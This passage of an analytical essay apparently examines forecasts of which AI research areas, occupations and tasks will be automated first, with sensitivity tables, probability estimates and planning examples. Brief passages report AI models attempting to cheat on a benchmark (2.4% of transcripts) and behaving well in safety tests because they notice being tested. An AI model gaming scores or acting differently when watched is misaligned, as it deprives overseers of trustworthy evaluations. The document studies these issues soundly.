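| Scheming | 0.4 | 9.00 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 8.75 | 4.375 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
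| Total | 8.6 | | 63.201 | | 34.76 |

Dividing by the total weight gives 63.201 ÷ 8.6 = 7.35 and, for alignment theory, 34.76 ÷ 8.6 = 4.04. Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points from the computing power factor, because theorists need almost none. It rates 3 or less on every other factor.

### Leaving out one factor at a time

A good way to test a weighted score is to drop each factor in turn and recalculate. There are 25 ways to pair a capabilities area with a safety area, and the last column below shows the number of pairs in which the capabilities area scores higher.

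| Factor left out | Capabilities average | Safety average | Pairs with capabilities first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 5.21 | 22 of 25 |
| Task length | 6.56 | 5.17 | 23 |
| Engineering, not insight | 6.31 | 5.27 | 20 |
| Data | 6.44 | 5.25 | 22 |
| Feedback quality | 6.02 | 5.94 | 13 |
| Labor, not computing | 7.27 | 4.03 | 25 |
| Scheming | 6.34 | 5.40 | 21 |
| Company incentive | 6.28 | 5.29 | 22 |

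The average for capabilities research is higher whichever factor is left out, but without feedback quality the lead almost disappears and the pairs split about evenly. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the claim that capabilities researchers can measure their progress and safety researchers mostly can't. It is reasonable to rely on that claim, since checkability was also the most successful of the simple rules for ranking tasks. But the other six factors add little support, so they shouldn't reassure somebody who doubts it.

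The computing factor has the opposite effect. With all seven factors, dangerous-capability evaluations score 5.93 and pre-training improvements score 5.37, so the evaluations come first. Without the computing factor, the order reverses, with evaluations at 5.23 and pre-training improvements at 6.70. Lowering the weight on computing from 2.5 to about 1.6 is enough to reverse it. Wehner admits being quite uncertain about the weights, so the forecast is very weak evidence about which of the two will be automated first.

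By contrast, agent scaffolding stays ahead of dangerous-capability evaluations until the weight on computing reaches 14.7, nearly six times Wehner's figure.

Twelve of the 25 comparisons keep the same direction whichever factor is left out, and in all twelve the capabilities area comes first:

- agent scaffolding before all five safety areas
- training efficiency before interpretability, scalable oversight and alignment theory
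- data generation and post-training before scalable oversight and alignment theory.

The same twelve comparisons hold if all seven factors get equal weight or if the weight on computing doubles, and none of them puts a safety area first. So the forecast supports a narrower claim than its headline, namely that AI will speed up some capabilities research before the more conceptual safety research. It gives little evidence about whether evaluations and AI control will come before or after most capabilities work.

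A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to account for computing power. Suppose that a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for training runs, and that AI makes the rest of the work instantaneous. The project then takes 30% as long as before, a speed-up of only 3.3 times. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up 10% or less of the original time. Wehner notes that extra labor might raise this limit by making better use of the available computing, for instance by designing better experiments. If it doesn't, a shortage of computing can rule out a tenfold speed-up, however high the ratings on feedback or data. If pre-training is limited in this way, it belongs last in the order rather than eighth.

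### Objections from readers

In a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the task-length ratings, which are almost equal on average for safety and capabilities research. Shah expects future AI to be excellent at tasks that take hours and to fail at tasks that take months. He argued that many areas of safety research could still make progress with tasks of minutes or hours, but that capabilities research would struggle.

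Wehner willingly deferred to Shah on this but asked why capabilities tasks should be longer and whether the argument covers every area. Shah answered that capabilities researchers usually need to measure how capable a model is. Once a model can do a week's work, the obvious test of a new version takes a very long time to run, so researchers have to work hard to develop faster tests or find a quick substitute. Shah exempted training efficiency, where the model's abilities stay fixed, and pre-training, which already has a good substitute in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also decided that the point belongs under feedback quality rather than task length.

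To model this objection, we can lower the feedback ratings of the three affected areas (post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding) to the safety average of 3.43. The capabilities average then drops from 6.45 to 5.83. This halves the lead over safety research, but capabilities still come first in 16 of the 25 pairs. I expect the true effect to be smaller, because a slow test still gives more feedback than no test.

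Shah also thought that the model should allow for AI that isn't scheming at all, in which case safety research might keep up. Wehner replied that the weight on scheming had already been halved, and that removing the factor didn't change the conclusion. The recalculation above supports this, although post-training and dangerous-capability evaluations are practically tied without the factor.

Other readers pointed to things the model leaves out. One who works on data generation would put that work earlier, because a lot of mediocre data can be useful, while many mediocre ideas for pre-training probably aren't. Another noticed that the list assumes today's language models. A breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind those models, takes insight rather than engineering. Wehner agreed that the forecast becomes much less relevant if advanced AI comes from a different approach.

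Wehner also raises the problem that a general advance in AI could speed up all ten areas nearly at once. Changing the weights cannot fix this. Because the scores have no unit of time, a lead of 1.24 points could mean two years or two weeks, so the order could be entirely right but hardly matter.

### From scores to probabilities

The ranking puts data generation ahead of post-training by less than 0.01 points and ahead of alignment theory by more than two, so each pair needs its own probability. The earlier formula for waiting times works here too, with the gap in scores in place of the gap in difficulty:

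P(A before B) = Φ( gap in scores ÷ (√2 × s) )

The forecaster has to choose s, the typical error in each score. Wehner doesn't give one, but we can estimate it from the accuracy of similar scores. When Adhikari compared exposure scores with Claude use, the scores put roughly 70% of pairs of occupations in the right order. If s is 1.4, the average probability that the predicted order is right, over all 45 pairs of research areas, is 0.71, which is about the accuracy those scores achieved. That may be too optimistic, because Adhikari's list mixed office work with physical work and was therefore easier to order.

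| Comparison | All factors | Lowest, leaving out one factor | Highest, leaving out one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding before alignment theory | 0.95 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| Post-training before scalable oversight | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Agent scaffolding before dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Training efficiency before AI control | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations before pre-training improvements | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

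A forecaster who can't decide whether a factor belongs in the model can average the probabilities from both versions. For evaluations against pre-training, weighting the versions with and without computing equally gives 0.42, which is close to even odds.

The probability that capabilities research is easier to speed up on average than safety research depends on whether the errors for each area are independent. If they are, many of them cancel in an average of five areas, and the probability is 0.92. If every area in a group shares the same error, nothing cancels and the probability is 0.73. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because one person judged feedback quality for all five safety areas, and a mistaken view of safety research would affect all of them together. In the 2016 survey, one surprise about language models similarly upset the order of dozens of pairs.

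### Evidence since January

The forecast depends heavily on feedback quality, so the most useful new evidence is about whether AI can make measurable progress on safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in scalable oversight, which Wehner ranked ninth. A weak model trained a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than the weak model, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

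This result seems to justify only a modest increase in scalable oversight's feedback rating, which is currently 3.88. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure, which most safety problems lack, and Claude's best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Raising the rating to 9.12, the same as training efficiency's, would increase scalable oversight's score from 4.76 to 6.28 and move it from ninth place to third.

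In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader test, in which Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, in other models. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. It also beat 28 human safety researchers, though they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts. This is some evidence about the scheming factor, although gaming a score is different from sabotaging research. Anthropic acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for how models behave in real use.

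These results suggest that safety research is less uniform than Wehner's ratings imply. AI can already make fast progress where someone has built a benchmark, but it is unclear how much of the field benchmarks cover. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) share Wehner's worry that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own, which supports giving low ratings to areas that depend on insight.

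Two results described earlier are evidence against where the ranking places training efficiency and dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's agents mostly failed at complex work on inference software, which is part of training efficiency. AI also did badly at designing tests for METR, which is similar to the work on dangerous-capability evaluations.

None of this evidence can settle the order, because nobody can observe how far a field would have got without AI. Wehner considered prediction markets but found it hard to write questions that would resolve clearly. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies separately track how much AI speeds up safety work and capabilities work, most simply through evaluations and staff surveys. They also suggest randomized trials, which take much more effort but would be worth it here, because researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can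 be badly wrong.

### A procedure for other lists

The same steps work for tasks, occupations or sectors.

1. Rate every item on each factor and look at the separate rankings before combining them. Where the factors agree, the weights hardly matter. Agent scaffolding, for example, beats scalable oversight on six factors and loses on computing by only 0.13.
2. Keep anything that could stop an item completely out of the sum. An occupation that rates 10 on six factors and 1 on law would still average 8.7 with equal weights, and so rank near the top, even if the law forbade AI to do the work. It is better to calculate the order without the law and then multiply by the chance that the law changes in time, as with the legal vetoes earlier.
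3. Turn the gaps in scores into probabilities, with an error taken from the record of similar forecasts rather than from the forecaster's confidence.
4. Drop each factor in turn, try other weights, and report only the comparisons that keep their direction. The rest should count as ties.
5. Write down in advance which evidence would change the forecast, and by how much. For Wehner's forecast that is mainly better measures of safety. If safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research has, the lead of 1.24 points would shrink to 0.06.

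## What a forecast of order is useful for, and where dates are still needed

An order without dates shows what to prepare for first, but not how long there is to prepare. For some decisions that is enough.

### Early changes alter what people can do later

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) makes the most detailed case that order is worth forecasting. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI's early effects will change who has power, which tools people have and what they think about AI, and that these changes will affect what people can do about the later effects. It illustrates this with three hypothetical paths to AGI. One involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than the last did.

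| Path | What changes before AGI | What to work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | very little, until a breakthrough sets off the explosion | automating safety research, preparing for a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI drives growth in many sectors, many people lose their jobs, and research speeds up | rules for AI agents, a healthy balance of power, effective governments |
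| Epistemics first | people rely on AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate | plans that need ambitious coordination, ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy |

Some of the priorities conflict. On the silent path, most other problems can reasonably wait until superintelligent AI can help with them. On the turbocharged path, waiting would be a mistake, because mass unemployment would come first and different people might be in government by the time AGI arrived. Lizka, who co-wrote the article, warns that preparation designed for a world like today's could be almost worthless.

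Forethought concludes that understanding the early changes would guide action at least as much as knowing the dates. I am convinced that the order matters, but less sure that it matters as much as the dates, because the three paths also differ in timing. If the economy took off only a month before the intelligence explosion, the order would match the turbocharged path, but the advice for the silent path would fit better, because an early change has to last long enough to alter institutions before it can alter anyone's priorities.

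The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) had already made a simpler version of the argument. Once AI is as good as human experts, companies could run billions of copies of it as workers, and governments would face the resulting upheaval before anyone built superintelligence. A society that handled the upheaval badly would probably handle superintelligence badly too. So far, AI's abilities have advanced much further than its effects on employment and growth, which looks more like the silent path than the turbocharged one.

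### Two changes in each field

AI can transform a field in two steps. First, people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. Later, human help becomes useless. Some people who work on AI strategy call the first step a "cyborg period", and chess and Go both went through one. People could have the most influence over the outcome during these periods, because AI makes them more powerful and they are still in charge.

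Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes three tests of how far AI has automated a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when work in the field could continue at all without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy", and the cyborg period ends, when removing the people would speed the work up.

A forecaster may need only one comparison. Suppose we want AI to help governments coordinate while people still matter in AI research. The cyborg period in each field has a start and an end, which makes four events and six possible orders. We get what we want in five of the six. The exception is the order in which the cyborg period in AI research ends before the one in coordination starts. The six orders aren't equally likely, but the forecaster only has to estimate the probability of that one.

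### Changing the order

The ten-area forecast of AI research is useful for a similar reason, since safety research helps more if it speeds up before capabilities research does. In a related example from Chan and colleagues, AI that predicts attacks would be most valuable if it arrived before AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) agrees with the ten-area forecast that capabilities research has the advantage, and adds a reason why safety is hard to measure. A model can behave well in a safety test because it has noticed that it is being tested, whereas it can't fake a high score on a hard coding test. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of such awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned being tested in only about 1%.

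People may be able to change this order. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that AI agents did no better when experienced researchers gave them a starting idea. The choice of benchmarks mattered more. Training against three to five benchmarks produced fixes that carried over to other tests, but training against only one did not. Building several good tests for each kind of misbehavior might therefore help safety research speed up sooner.

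The ten-area forecast gives a rough idea of how much better tests could help safety research. If the scores within each group share their errors, safety research has a 27% chance of being easier to speed up than capabilities research on average. The chance would be 49% if safety research had feedback as good as that of capabilities research. Even if safety research came first, that might not be enough. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

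People can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. If funders read that AI will automate capabilities research before safety research, and they reverse the order by paying for better safety tests, the forecast was useful but will be scored as wrong. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true, for instance if investors read that AI will automate coding before law and put their money into coding tools. The forecaster can handle both problems by giving one probability for the case where people act and another for the case where they don't, then scoring only the one that applies. This is mainly needed in forecasts for governments, large funders and AI companies, since one student's choice of career won't change the order.

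### Two objections

The order hardly matters if everything arrives at once. Forethought replies to this objection that current AI already seems close to being able to transform parts of society, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. These are good reasons to expect some large changes before AGI, but they don't show that the changes will come early enough for anyone to act on the warning.

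In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance of less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. On those figures, the objection could well be right for the last steps before superintelligence, but there is still a 40% chance of having at least three years in which to use a forecast of the order.

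Narayanan thinks we don't need to predict breakthroughs at all. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that new technology spreads slowly enough for people to adapt to what they can already see. Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had plenty of time to work out how to compensate drivers. They didn't use it, and some people now want to ban the cars.

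This view also relies on a forecast of order, that AI will be able to do a job long before most employers use it for that job. That has been a good forecast for radiologists and drivers, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for anyone else to adopt the technology. Governments also can't prepare for every visible technology at once, so they still need some idea of which will spread first.

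### Choosing a career

In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared seven exposure scores to see what the scores could offer students. They built one of the seven from about 1.9 million Claude queries and data on how people use ChatGPT at work. Because the most exposed jobs differed from score to score, they averaged five of the scores. They left out Frey and Osborne's, which was the oldest, and Massenkoff and McCrory's, which was very similar to the one Steele and Cruz built.

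They then sorted 863 occupations by pay and average exposure. Healthcare practice, which includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had the most jobs with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Many jobs that need an associate degree or trade training, such as plumber and dental hygienist, were also in this group. Most jobs in management, finance, computing, engineering and law were above the median in both pay and exposure.

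The average depends on the quality of the scores that go into it. Steele and Cruz's own score assumes that AI could do 80% of most of the tasks people use Claude for most often, and 5% of any task that doesn't appear in the Claude records, which is 85% of tasks. Averaging cancels errors when the scores are noisy measures of the same thing, but Webb's patents and the chatbot records measure quite different things. Steele and Cruz don't test whether the average predicts what happens to jobs.

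"Low exposure" here means only that an occupation ranks below the median, so half of all occupations would qualify even if AI were about to automate everything. The ranking can help a student choose between two careers with similar pay and training, but it can't show whether either will last.

Bank tellers show why dates matter. Steele and Cruz recount that the number of tellers grew between 1975 and 2010 despite the spread of cash machines, because banks opened more branches. The number then fell by two-thirds after customers started banking on their phones. A forecast that put tellers early in the order would have been the same for someone who became a teller in 1975 and someone who became one in 2008, but the first could have had a 35-year career before the decline.

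Long training makes the date even more important. Suppose that seven years of training cost a student $50,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and then raise the student's pay by $50,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the student breaks even 14 years after starting. If AI has a median wait of eleven years to automate the job, with the same uncertainty as item B in the earlier model, the chance that the job lasts that long is 39%. If every wait on the list were twice as long, the order would be the same, but the chance would be 70%. (These figures are invented.)

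A ranking of occupations is little help to pension funds and electricity companies, which need dates. A pension fund has to estimate how many years its members will pay in. An electricity company that takes out a 30-year loan to supply data centers has to estimate how much power they will buy in each of those years.

Even if the order of automation stays the same, the date also affects how well prepared society is overall. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* notes that if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, people first get another eight or 18 years of progress in fields such as science and philosophy.

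### Retraining workers and preparing regulators

A government that can retrain 10,000 people a year can use a forecast of the order to decide whom to retrain first, but it needs dates to decide whether 10,000 is enough. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, since retraining doesn't automatically speed up when AI progress does. The government also needs to know how long a worker's new occupation is likely to last after AI automates the old one. If a bookkeeper spends two years learning a job that AI automates a year later, the retraining is wasted even though the forecast had the order right.

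Regulators can use the order of arrival to decide who should start first if they all need about the same time to prepare, but otherwise it can mislead them. Suppose AI will be ready to drive trucks in six years and to prescribe drugs in eight. The transport regulator needs two years to write its rules and the drug regulator needs five. The drug regulator then has to start in three years and the transport regulator in four, even though AI will be ready to drive trucks first.

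If AI takes twice as long, it will be ready to drive in year 12 and to prescribe in year 16. The transport regulator then has to start in year 10 and the drug regulator in year 11, so the transport regulator starts first. In general, the regulator with the later technology should start first if its extra preparation time is longer than the gap between the arrival of the two technologies. A government with limited staff can decide which regulator should start first without knowing either date, as long as it can estimate the gap.

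### Plans that wait for a signpost

A forecast of order is most useful in a plan of the form "when AI automates X, start Y". For example, a government could start retraining paralegals once half of firms use AI for bookkeeping without checking each entry. If AI progresses more slowly than expected, the plan starts later, so nobody has to forecast how fast AI will progress overall. But X has to be likely to come before the change that Y prepares for, somebody has to notice when X happens, and enough time has to remain for Y.

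Some milestones are easy to miss. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. Nobody would hand a whole research program to AI that could barely keep it going, so this milestone could pass without anyone knowing, and a government that waited for it before acting might never act.

A signpost can also become too expensive to keep measuring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures model, worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are much more expensive to create and to time people on. METR was still publishing updates in November 2026, but a plan that relies on one measurement needs a substitute in case that measurement stops. Epoch AI is skeptical of using benchmarks, even expensive and realistic ones such as OpenAI's GDPval, to anticipate when AI will be able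 to do a job.

Chan and colleagues recommend watching several measures together. For AI research, these include how researchers divide their time, what share of spending goes to capital such as computing rather than labor, and how often AI subverts its instructions. A rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if the number of defects in AI's work were rising too. A plan could therefore take effect only after two or three such measures have moved, which makes a false alarm less likely but delays the response.

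### Forecasting the gap between two events

A forecast of the gap estimates the time between AI automating task A and automating task B. The regulators need this estimate, as does anyone who plans to use the automation of A as a signpost for B. It is less reliable than a forecast of order because the overall pace of AI progress affects the length of the gap but not the order.

The earlier model of waiting times shows how much reliability is lost. In its starting case, the median wait was six years for A and eleven for B.

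| | A comes first | A comes at least two years before B | A comes at least five years before B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 92% | 72% | 45% |
| Pace twice as uncertain | 92% | 63% | 45% |
| Everything three times sooner | 92% | 39% | 13% |

The forecast order is equally reliable in all three cases. But suppose a government needs two years to prepare for B and starts when A arrives. It has a 72% chance of being ready in the starting case, and a 39% chance if AI arrives three times sooner.

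Forecasting a ratio instead of a number of years can recover some of the reliability. The claim that B takes about 1.8 times as long as A doesn't depend on the pace. Forecasters also learn a good deal about the pace when A arrives. If A arrives in year six and B hasn't arrived yet, the 80% interval for B narrows from roughly 4–33 years to about 7–19 years. This works only if the two dates share most of their error, which was not the case for the milestones in the 2016 survey.

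The AI Futures Project's experience suggests that gaps between milestones can be harder to forecast than dates. Kokotajlo trusts the project's model less on how fast the last steps to superintelligence will go than on when they will begin. Those steps may also go faster if they begin earlier. AI's research ability accelerates at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that this link is real, since AI would have far more computing power to use if the steps began later.

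A forecaster can also get the order right and the gap badly wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches a given time horizon on METR's tasks about 16 months after it does so on the easily checked ones. The author's forecast implied a gap of seven months.
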